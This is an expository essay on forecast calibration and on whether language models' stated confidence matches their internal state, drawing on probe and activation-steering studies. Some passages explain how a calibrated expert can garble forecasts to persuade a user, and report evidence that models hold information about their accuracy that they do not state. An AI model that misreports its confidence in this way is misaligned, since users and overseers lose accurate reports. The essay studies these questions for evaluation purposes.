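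Hart's 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker, with a finite number of days and a finite list of permitted forecasts. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she would know the chance of rain each day and could announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast. If the permitted forecasts are multiples of 10%, she says 70% when the true chance is between 65% and 75%. After enough such days, the observed frequency of rain will probably be within five points of that range, and so within about ten points of her forecast. She therefore has a reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies that keeps her calibrated.

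If the forecaster can hold her error below some level against any strategy she knows in advance, then in finite games where players can randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives her a single randomised strategy that does so against all of them. Without the theorem, this wouldn't normally follow from having a reply to each strategy, just as every child has a mother but, as Hart points out, no one is the mother of all children.

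The minimax proof shows that the strategy exists but not how to construct it. In one construction, the forecaster keeps a running gap for each permitted forecast, equal to the number of rainy days on which she gave that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. If she has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 11 of them, the gap is 11 − 8 = 3. If she has said 50% on 20 days and it rained on 9, the gap is 9 − 10 = −1.

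If any forecast has a gap of zero, she uses it. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often at the lower one and too seldom at the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because at 0% it can only have rained too often and at 100% only too seldom. Here the pair is 40% and 50%. If she says 40%, rain makes her record worse and a dry day improves it. If she says 50%, the effects are reversed. The gap at 40% is three times as large, so she says 50% three times as often, with probability 3/4. The harm and benefit then cancel on average whatever the rainmaker does, except for a small remainder from the spacing of the forecasts.

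Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, call this idea forecast hedging and describe it as choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve. Dawid had already mentioned forecasters who "cheat" by quoting probabilities other than their own to look better calibrated. A forecaster who hedges doesn't need an opinion about the weather to misreport, because she can choose her forecasts using only her past forecasts and their outcomes.

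### What the theorem does not promise

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. In Hart's version, $N^3$ days are enough to bring the expected ECE down to $1/N$. That is 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for an error of one point. These are upper limits, and better procedures may need fewer days. But Hart cites a proof by Qiao and Valiant that no procedure can guarantee an error that shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of days.

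The error also can't vanish if the forecaster's possible forecasts always stay some minimum distance apart. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes a rainmaker who makes it dry when the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a chance of rain above 50%, and wet otherwise. Against this rainmaker, the error keeps returning to at least a quarter of the minimum distance, which is 2.5 percentage points for forecasts in multiples of 10%.

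Belot notes that randomising is useless if the outcome can respond to the announced forecast. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail may cause depositors to withdraw their money. The theorem applies only if the random draw stays secret until the outcome is fixed.

The theorem does not guarantee resolution. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with weather that alternates daily between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. An expert who hedges to guarantee her calibration would have to ignore any such pattern she had noticed.

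Checking calibration only on selected days makes the test harder. Dawid suggests looking only at days that follow rain. When rainy and dry days alternate, it never rains on those days, so a forecaster who always says 50% fails. But Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass every test on a countable list, even an infinite one, whatever happens, as long as the forecaster knows which tests are on it.

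Lehrer's result is less damaging for the tester than it sounds, because each added test forces the forecaster to learn the pattern it checks. To pass the test on days after rain, she has to give probabilities near 0 on those days and near 1 on the others. Her forecasts are then as good as the expert's, even if she started out ignorant. She can pass with uninformative forecasts only when the test is plain calibration, which checks no pattern beyond the forecasts themselves.

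### Calibeating

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score tests expertise better than calibration does. They divide the Brier score into the calibration error and a "refinement score", which is the uncertainty term minus resolution. Lower refinement scores are better. Anyone can drive the calibration error toward zero, so the refinement score is the part that reflects expertise.

With hindsight, ordinary recalibration can fix a poorly calibrated expert's calibration without giving up her resolution, but it needs observed frequencies that she wouldn't know at the time and that may change. Foster and Hart prove that she can do almost as well day by day if she replaces each forecast with the average outcome on *previous* occasions when she gave the same forecast. In the long run, the new forecasts beat the old ones in Brier score by at least the old calibration error, which is why Foster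 and Hart call this "calibeating".

The price of not having hindsight is small. With $m$ different forecasts and $t$ occasions, it is at most

$$m\,\frac{\ln t + 1}{t}$$

Reporter C used two confidence levels across 1,000 answers and had a Brier score of 0.172, of which 0.022 was calibration error. Without that error, the score would be 0.150. The day-by-day correction would add at most 2 × 7.9/1,000, or about 0.016, to this, so the corrected score would be no worse than 0.166. If C continued at the same rates for 10,000 answers, the correction would add at most 0.002, and the score would be at most 0.152, close to B's 0.15.

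Unlike ordinary recalibration, this guarantee doesn't depend on the future resembling the past. It holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, provided that the forecaster uses few enough different forecasts. The forecasts can be labels such as "a red day" instead of probabilities, so the method would also work for Yates's stock analyst, who sorted outcomes into perfect groups but gave those groups meaningless probabilities.

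The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated. Foster and Hart therefore give a randomised version that is calibrated (up to the spacing of its forecasts) and has a refinement score at least as good as the original's in the long run. Another version does this for several forecasters at once. None of these corrections can turn an ignorant forecaster into an expert. For example, if a forecaster always gives the same forecast, calibeating produces a running average of the outcomes.

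### Merging groups keeps calibration and loses resolution

An informed expert has a different way to pass. Suppose that her beliefs are calibrated. Group $k$ contains a share $s_k$ of the cases, she believes that each has probability $p_k$, and a fraction $p_k$ of them come true. Now she merges several of these groups and reports their average for every case in the merged group:

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_k s_k p_k}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_k s_k$$

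The cases that come true in the merged group make up a share $\sum_k s_k p_k$ of all cases, and the whole group makes up a share $S$. The observed frequency in the group is therefore $\sum_k s_k p_k / S = \bar p$, so the new report is also calibrated.

To see what happens to resolution, write $p_k - b$ as $(p_k - \bar p) + (\bar p - b)$, where $b$ is the base rate, and square it. The cross terms cancel when added up, because the $p_k$ average to $\bar p$, which leaves

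$$\sum_k s_k(p_k-b)^2 = S(\bar p-b)^2 + \sum_k s_k(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The left-hand side is what the groups contributed to resolution before the merger, and the first term on the right is what the merged group contributes. The difference is the last term, which can't be negative. Resolution therefore falls, or stays the same if all the $p_k$ were equal. Any lost resolution becomes grouping loss, and the Brier score gets worse by the same amount.

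She can also merge parts of groups instead of whole ones. If she splits a group at random, each part has the same frequency in the long run, and she can then merge the parts with others. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. She can say 60% on a random two-thirds of the 80% days and a random one-third of the 20% days, and 40% on all the others. It then rains on 60% of the days when she says 60% and 40% of the days when she says 40%. By repeatedly splitting and merging, she can produce any garbling of her beliefs, and the result is calibrated if she reports the average each time.

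Statisticians use the same operation to rank forecasters. DeGroot and Fienberg proposed in 1982 that one forecaster is at least as good as another if she could imitate him by randomising her own reports, using no other information. Bröcker, who extends this ordering to events with more than two outcomes, describes an imitator with a large archive of both forecasters' past reports. She draws at random from the reports he made on past days when her report was the same as today's. If her imitation has the same statistical relation to the outcomes as his forecasts, she is "sufficient" for him. If both are also calibrated, DeGroot and Fienberg call her at least as refined as him.

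The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every user, whatever decision they face, can do at least as well with the original. So a garbled report never helps anyone who would act on the full one, and usually harms someone.

Some forecasters can't be ranked this way. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 0% on a fifth of days and 62.5% on the rest, while another says 100% on a fifth and 37.5% on the rest. If both are calibrated, each has a resolution of 0.0625 and a Brier score of 0.1875. But neither can imitate the other, because only the first can identify days that are certain to be dry and only the second can identify days that are certain to be wet. Which forecaster is more useful depends on which of those the user needs to know.

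### An adviser who wants proposals funded

On average, users who act on a garbled but calibrated report do no worse than they would without it, but they may do no better. Suppose an adviser knows which 30 of 100 research proposals are sound and wants as many of the 100 funded as possible. The reviewer knows only that 30% are sound. He gains 1 from funding a sound proposal and loses 1 from funding an unsound one, so he will fund any proposal that she rates at 50% or more.

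If she is honest, she rates the 30 sound proposals at 100% and the other 70 at 0%, and he funds 30. But she can also rate the 30 sound proposals and 30 unsound ones at 50%, and the remaining 40 at 0%. She is still perfectly calibrated, because half of the proposals rated at 50% are sound and none of those rated at 0% are, but he now funds 60.

| Ratings | Funded | Reviewer's gain | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
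|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 30% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The reviewer's gain from 30 sound proposals exactly offsets his loss on 30 unsound ones, so he would have done as well without an adviser. Yet her Brier score of 0.15 is better than the base rate's 0.21, and someone who judged her by calibration and the Brier score would conclude that she was helping him. She does give him real information, because the 40 proposals she rated at 0% are all unsound, but he would have rejected those anyway.

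Funding only proposals rated *above* 50% would hardly help him, because she could put 29 unsound proposals with the 30 sound ones and rate all 59 at about 51%. A 90% threshold would work better. She could then add only three unsound proposals (a success rate of 30/33), and he would gain 27. But he would also have to reject proposals that were probably sound whenever an honest adviser rated them below 90%.

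### The best strategy for an expert under test

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) works out how much an informed expert can gain in this way. In its model, the expert knows the true chance of each outcome and gives a forecast every period. The user knows nothing about the process that produces the outcomes or about the expert's strategy. He compares her past forecasts with the outcomes and, if the average gap is within a margin, takes the new forecast at face value and chooses the best action for himself based on it. If the gap is larger, she incurs a penalty for that period. The margin shrinks over time, but slowly enough that an honest expert rarely fails the test by bad luck.

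Jain and Perchet prove that, for a process with stable statistics, an expert who must stay calibrated can in the long run produce exactly those distributions of forecasts that she could get by pooling true probabilities and reporting the averages. Economists call these distributions mean-preserving contractions. Averaging pulls forecasts closer together, so she can hide differences between cases but can't exaggerate them. In the paper's example, the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%. A forecaster who says 60% and 40% can pass the calibration test, while one who says 100% and 0% fails.

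This turns the expert's problem into Bayesian persuasion, a problem economists had already solved. In the theory, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what she will reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule responds rationally. The funding numbers match their best-known example, in which 30% of defendants are guilty and a prosecutor designs investigations so that a judge convicts 60%. Jain and Perchet prove that the expert's best long-run payoff under the calibration test equals the sender's best payoff in the matching persuasion problem.

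The theory also gives a way to calculate that payoff from a graph of the expert's payoff against her forecast. The graph's concave envelope is the lowest curve that lies on or above it and never bends upward. If the expert knows every outcome, as the adviser does, her best average payoff is the envelope's height at the base rate. The adviser's payoff from a forecast $f$ is 1 if $f$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at $f=0$ to 1 at $f=0.5$, so its height at the base rate of 0.3 is 0.6, or 60 proposals out of 100. Her payoff from any forecast is at most $2f$, and calibrated forecasts average 0.3, so she can't average more than 0.6.

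Persuasion theory normally requires the sender to commit, because otherwise the receiver would have no reason to believe her. In this model the calibration test replaces that commitment. The user can trust that half of the proposals rated at 50% are sound, because the sender would fail the test if they weren't. The penalty for failing must be high enough, since she might otherwise prefer to fail sometimes if that left a more favourable mix of outcomes for the periods in which she passes. Jain and Perchet show that this gain is at most proportional to how often she fails, so a large enough penalty always outweighs it.

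An informed expert can still gain more under the test than an ignorant one, though the user may not benefit. An ignorant expert can pass by using Foster and Vohra's method. Jain and Perchet show that if the outcomes follow an ergodic Markov chain, a process whose frequencies settle down over time, she can guarantee herself about what she would get by always reporting the base rate. In the funding example, she would say 30% for every proposal and the reviewer would fund none, whereas the informed adviser gets 60 funded because she knows which ones to mix.

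A user who learns from experience instead of using a calibration test can be more vulnerable. Jain and Perchet consider a user who responds to each label mostly with the action that has worked best for that label so far. In their example, the expert uses the labels "low" and "high" consistently for the first half of the game and then swaps them. The user adjusts only gradually, and his outdated responses raise the expert's average payoff to 28/11, or about 2.55, compared with 2 under the calibration test. The participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to read distorted reports quite well, but the distortion in that experiment did not change midway.

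### Paying the adviser by a proper score

If the adviser's pay depends only on her Brier score and she can't influence the outcomes, unlike a model that fails on purpose, she does best by reporting honestly. The garbled ratings worsen her score by 0.15 with no benefit to her.

The funding adviser, however, also cares about what the reviewer does with her ratings. Suppose the reviewer pays her $w$ times one minus the squared error for each proposal, and each funded proposal is worth $v$ to her. Raising her rating of an unsound proposal from 0% to 50% costs her $0.25w$ and gains her $v$ by getting it funded. If nobody checks her calibration, she is honest only if $w$ is at least $4v$.

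If she also has to pass a calibration test, she has to lower her rating of a sound proposal from 100% to 50% for every unsound one she raises. Each additional funded proposal then costs her $0.5w$, so $w$ only has to be at least $2v$. The test halves the payment needed to keep her honest in this example, even though calibration alone couldn't stop her from misreporting. But the reviewer may not know what a funded proposal is worth to her. He also has to learn whether the proposals he rejected were sound, or he can't score most of her ratings.

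Jain and Perchet's example of a financial platform shows the same balance. The chance of a good market is 5% half the time and 95% the other half, and the platform knows which. It gains reputation in proportion to $(f-0.5)^2$, where $f$ is its forecast. It also earns more when the forecast leaves users unsure, because they then spend more time on the site. For some values of these two benefits, the platform does best by always forecasting either 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it says 15% eight times out of nine and 85% otherwise, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 95%.

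With a base rate of 50%, the average of $(f-0.5)^2$ over calibrated forecasts is their resolution. The reputation benefit is therefore equivalent to a payment based on the Brier score, yet the platform still withholds information. Withholding lowers its resolution from 0.2025 to 0.1225 and raises its Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.1275. If reputation counts for more, the forecasts that benefit the platform most become more precise. Jain and Perchet leave open which other tests would make truthful forecasting the expert's best strategy.

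### Knowing what the expert could have said

Only someone who knows that the adviser could have scored 0 can tell from her Brier score of 0.15 that she withheld something. A second adviser might rely on a screening test that passes every sound proposal but also 30 of the 70 unsound ones. She would believe, and report, that each of the 60 proposals that passed has a 50% chance of being sound. Her ratings and their outcomes would be identical to the first adviser's, and so would every score calculated from them. Both advisers would also have the same calibration error, resolution, Brier score and AUROC (about 0.79) as Reporter B, although Reporter B's base rate was 70%.

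Neither more data nor a stricter score would distinguish the two advisers. The reviewer could look for grouping loss, for example by checking whether the proposals rated at 50% were sound more often when they included a pilot study. But finding grouping loss would show only that the information existed, not whether the adviser ignored it or never noticed it.

Even a very strict calibration test has this limitation. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a stricter test than ordinary calibration must agree in the long run. But the probabilities they agree on depend on the information the forecasts use. The second adviser's 50% is correct given her screening test, even though the first adviser knows enough to correctly say 100% or 0%.

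To show that an expert is withholding information, the reviewer needs evidence of what she knows that doesn't come from her reports. He might find another expert who has seen the same material, or notes she wrote before she had a reason to withhold information. With a language model, researchers can also examine the internal computation, and some have found signs that models have more information about their answers than they report.

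## Whether stated confidence is what the model believes

Calibration scores don't measure what a model believes, so neither a good score nor a bad one shows whether the model's stated confidence matches its belief.

If a model's beliefs are miscalibrated, its confidence reports cannot both be calibrated and match those beliefs. Suppose a model is internally certain of 600 answers, of which 540 are right. If it reports 100% for each, its reports match its beliefs but are overconfident by ten percentage points. If the developer then recalibrates the reports so that users see 90%, they are calibrated but no longer match the model's beliefs, because the model is as certain as before.

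In 2026, several research groups tried to measure a model's confidence separately from its statements, but they measured different things, and each measurement depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

### Four candidates for a model's belief

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey tied degrees of belief to betting. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) follow him by defining a model's confidence in an answer as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right. Researchers can't observe that price directly, so they use substitutes.

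| Candidate | What researchers record | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of the words in the answer | The model is likelier to write an answer only because it is likelier to be true |
| Agreement between samples | The share of repeated answers that match | The model gives each answer as often as it believes it |
| Activations | The output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal state | The model itself uses the information that the classifier finds |
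| Behavior | Whether the model answers or abstains | Researchers know how sure the model must be before it answers |

The assumption about token probabilities fails for a question such as "Name a prime number below 10". A model might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 25% each and be certain that all four are right. Even when only one answer is right, its token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probability. They tested five open models on four sets of questions. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the better ECE. The AUROC comparison also reversed in 8. Anyone who treats token probability as the model's belief therefore has to choose which context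 to measure it in.

Matta and colleagues call the assumption about repeated answers "sampling faithfulness". It conflicts with another part of their account, in which a rational model whose only goal is accuracy always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. A model that assigns 60% to one answer and 40% to another would give the first every time, so agreement would be 100%. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which the researcher sets. At the temperature of 0.5 that Matta and colleagues used, a one-token answer with a probability of 60%, whose only alternative has a probability of 40%, comes up about 69% of the time.

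Behavior is closest to Ramsey's idea, but a cautious model with high confidence can behave like a bold one with low confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told GPT-4o to answer a multiple-choice question only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its recalibrated token probability was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. Instead, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. Either it was less confident than its token probability implied or it was more cautious than instructed, and its choices alone don't show which.

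In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to a model generally mean the claim literally. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. They warn that even if models do have them, the usual experimental methods may not track them, in which case most published attributions would be false.

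*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also from 2024, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four conditions for calling a representation inside a model belief-like. The representation should be accurate, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. Calibration scores are evidence of accuracy at most. The experiments below mostly concern coherence and use.

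### How closely stated and internal confidence agree

In the broadest comparison so far, models' stated confidence hardly rose and fell with token probability from question to question, though it should have if both expressed the same thing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and this rating was compared with the probability the model gave to that option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, so one measure accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

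The results look more favorable when averaged over whole tasks. The correlation between a model's average stated confidence and its average token probability was 0.48 across all combinations of task, model and prompt. But much of this correlation arose because models trained to follow instructions had higher values on both measures than base models, which have only learned to continue text. Among the instruction-trained models alone, the correlation between averages was practically zero.

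However, a weak correlation is poor evidence of insincerity, because it can also arise when either measure barely varies. Small base models mostly rated their confidence as 8 or 10, and large instruction-trained models often had token probabilities close to 1. A model that was nearly certain of everything and sincerely reported this would show almost no correlation. Zhang and colleagues find that the spread of the scores explains much of the pattern, and more of it than model size or family does.

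Instruction training had mixed effects. The average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was 0.172 for instruction-trained models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But after instruction training, stated confidence was clearly further from actual accuracy, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191, and somewhat further from token probability, with a distance of 0.271 against 0.241.

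The wording of the prompt also affects the reports. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question, stated confidence rose but came no closer to the token probabilities. This suggests that part of the reported number reflects the tone of the conversation.

Kumaran and colleagues found a higher correlation, about 0.3 to 0.4, in experiments with four larger models and one set of factual questions. They also trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The classifier could predict both stated confidence and token probability, each largely independently of the other. They conclude that each measure only partly reflects a richer internal state. On that view, the two can disagree without either being false.

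### Coherence tests

Probabilities have to obey certain rules, whatever the facts are. Someone who gives 90% to each of two incompatible answers should be willing to pay 90 cents each for two contracts, one per answer, that pay $1 if the answer is right. At most one contract pays out, so she loses at least 80 cents. Matta and colleagues use such rules to test whether a model's confidences could come from one consistent set of beliefs. They ran the main tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using 16 answers per question.

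- The confidences in all the different answers to a question must add up to 1.
- Confidence in the answer to a two-step question must equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step, given the first.
- Confidence in a question can't exceed confidence in an easier question that it entails. The easier question here is the second step alone, with the correct answer to the first step supplied.

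Calibration guarantees none of this. A base-rate reporter that gives 0.7 to each of two incompatible answers gives them a total of 1.4, which exceeds the maximum of 1. If it also gives 0.7 to a two-step question and to each of its steps, it breaks the product rule, because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. It passes the third test only because it always gives the same number.

Stated confidence failed the first test badly. The model's confidence in its different answers to a question should add up to 1, but the total was off by 5.06 on average, because the model was nearly certain of each answer when asked about it separately. Stated confidence did better on the product rule, with an average deviation of 0.06, but mostly because multiplying numbers near 1 gives a number near 1. Agreement between samples passes the first test automatically, since the shares of the different answers must add up to 1. Its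 average deviation on the product rule was 0.257, and on 31% of the questions it was higher for the two-step question than for the easier one.

Matta and colleagues present these failures as incoherence that calibration hides, but their figures illustrate this poorly because the stated confidences were also very badly calibrated. On 1,500 factual questions from SimpleQA, the stated confidences had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.778, compared with 0.251 for agreement. The square of 0.778, about 0.61, can be compared with the calibration term of the Brier score, which was 0.022 for Reporter C. Any user who checked the calibration of these stated confidences would have rejected them without a coherence test.

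It is also unclear how many of the 31% are contradictions in the model's beliefs. Suppose the question is which river runs through a composer's birthplace. The model is 80% sure that he was born in Cologne and certain that Cologne is on the Rhine, so it is at least 80% sure of "the Rhine". But he was born in Leipzig. When told this, the model is only 50% sure which river runs through Leipzig. The test counts this drop in confidence as a violation, but the model has not contradicted itself. It was wrong about the first step, the birthplace, and the correction left it with a harder question. Repeating the test only on questions where the model gets the first step right would remove most such cases.

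Sampling noise could account for other violations. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, the share in 16 samples has a standard error of ten percentage points. When the true shares for the two questions are close, chance will often put them in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues respond that the violations are not noise, because larger samples made inconsistency worse. But the analysis they cite measured how agreement changes when a question is reworded, not how often a harder question gets a higher confidence score than an easier one.

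Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation may come from the measure instead of the model. They suggest attributing violations to the model's beliefs only if the measure is stable when questions are reworded. Agreement isn't stable in this sense, since rewording a question changed it by 0.163 on average. By their own rule, the 31% violation rate can't be attributed to the model alone, yet they later call the violations "model-level failures". Five other models had violation rates between 14% and 40%, but with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, which implies at most a few dozen questions per model.

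Even a real violation would not prove that the model has no beliefs, since people have beliefs and still often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts. It would show that we can't take all the model's stated confidences at face value as probabilities.

### What a classifier can find in a forecasting model

Another approach is to look inside the model for confidence that it doesn't state. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out right. Their main subject was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model specialized for questions about future events. They also tested two general models from the GLM family. (Some of them work for Eternis, which built the forecaster, and others for Goodfire, a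 company that studies the internal workings of AI models.)

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe halved the ECE but was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. We would expect the same result from recalibration. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could correct this overconfidence without examining the model's internals. The lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that the model had information that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

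The GLM results are stronger because the probes also had a higher AUROC. Some of this advantage may have come from forecasts where the model had already written its answer or probability in its reasoning. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these forecasts, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the second is compatible with no difference. At least one of the two models had information about its own accuracy that was not reflected in its stated probability.

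Other experiments in the same paper link the stated probability to the model's internal state. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from Eternis-Forecaster's prompt one at a time, or added a fabricated one. The resulting changes in the probe's output and the stated probability had a correlation of 0.57 and were in the same direction in 84% of cases. The written reasoning was less faithful than the stated probability. Removing an article clearly moved the forecast in 460 cases, and in 107 of those the reasoning didn't change beyond normal variation, but the probe's output usually still moved with the forecast.

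A larger version of the forecaster also stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned first, with a correlation of 0.90 on the main test questions. This suggests that its stated confidence is mostly determined before it writes any reasoning.

### The objection that readable information is not belief

A probe may detect signs of error in a model's internal states even when the model doesn't believe it is wrong, just as a blood test can show that someone is ill before she suspects anything. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of forecasts labeled right or wrong. A probe trained this way can learn which internal patterns tend to accompany errors, even if the model makes no use of those patterns. The same objection applies to the hidden-state classifier that did so well at choosing which answers to check.

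Herrmann and Levinstein intend their condition of use to exclude such cases. To meet it, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the model's behavior changes too. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, which answered multiple-choice questions with four real options and a fifth for abstaining. They averaged the model's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred a real option to abstaining, and on 25 where the preference was weak. The difference between the averages gave them a direction. They added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions, a technique called activation steering.

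Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As the model went from answering a third of the questions to answering nearly all of them, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. So the model uses at least some of the internal state that researchers can read.

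It is less clear that this state is confidence. The strength of preference that defined the direction was the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Adding the direction might therefore make the model abstain less without making it more confident in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues calculate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving from the abstention option to the real options. But the model chooses the option with the highest probability, so this explanation comes close to restating the effect.

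### Whether a model will stand by its answer

A later study avoids part of this problem by measuring stated confidence before the model knows that it can abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models first answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know" instead. Kumaran then compared how well the stated confidence predicted two things:

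$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC for the decision to commit} - \text{AUROC for correctness}$$

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by an answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The gap averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. For token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a sign of readiness to commit than as an estimate of correctness.

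A gap of this size isn't by itself evidence of insincerity. Suppose Reporter B believes its own calibrated numbers and commits to every answer at 0.9 and to none at 0.4. Its confidence predicts whether it commits to an answer with an AUROC of 1, but predicts whether the answer is correct with an AUROC of only 0.79. A model that reports exactly what it believes can therefore show a gap, here 0.21, because it acts on a threshold. The gap shrinks if the model applies the threshold less strictly.

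Kumaran anticipates this objection and removes from the stated confidence whatever it shares with the token probabilities. Those probabilities were the best available predictor of correctness in the four models that answered without reasoning first. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither.

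The argument holds only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. Someone who is irrationally sure of an answer will sincerely report high confidence and stand by the answer. Her excess certainty will predict her decision but not whether she is right. The experiment can't distinguish this mistaken confidence from a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness. Kumaran allows that an estimate of correctness can be wrong and still count as confidence.

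The study gives more support than its title suggests to the view that stated confidence reflects what a model believes. Someone who follows Ramsey and identifies beliefs by the actions they produce would expect sincere reports to predict what a model does, including when it is wrong. The same finding is a warning to users, because a model's willingness to stand by an answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

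Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations, recorded immediately after it answered and before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. On activations from before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. The activations after answering also fell into two distinct groups. The smaller group contained 15.7% of cases, almost exactly the share of answers the model later withheld (15.3%). The model had in effect largely decided whether to abstain before abstaining was mentioned.

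He then steered this model along a direction that separated high from low *stated* confidence, after removing the part that overlapped with token probability. Pushing toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. This links stated confidence to something that guides the model's choices, and it is better evidence than the earlier experiment because the direction came from answers given when the model could not abstain.

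This evidence still does not show that the model has a particular degree of belief in each answer. Steering added the same direction on every question, so it may have changed how cautious the model was in general. The test covered 200 questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

### Training stated confidence on repeated answers

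If a model has informative internal confidence that it doesn't state, training might teach the model to report it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its last layer reached 0.805.

The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times. Cacioli counted how many of the ten answers were right and turned the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to give its most common answer and state the target confidence. He had preregistered the plan, including a rule to train only on questions whose most common answer was right.

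The planned experiment failed. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The rule had excluded nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model trained mostly on examples with 95% confidence and learned to output 95%. Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Because this second attempt was not in the registered plan, he describes it as exploratory and in need of replication.

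The retrained model's stated confidence was informative but crude. On almost every question it stated either 5% or 95%, and it was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points lower than before training. On MMLU, a set of questions unlike those in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

Setting the targets requires an answer key, because they are based on how many of the model's sampled answers are right. Cacioli nevertheless describes them as coming from the model's own sampling behavior, without an external judge of correctness. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, agreement is 100% but the target is 5%. The use of an answer key also explains why the count of right answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.999, which agreement alone could hardly achieve.

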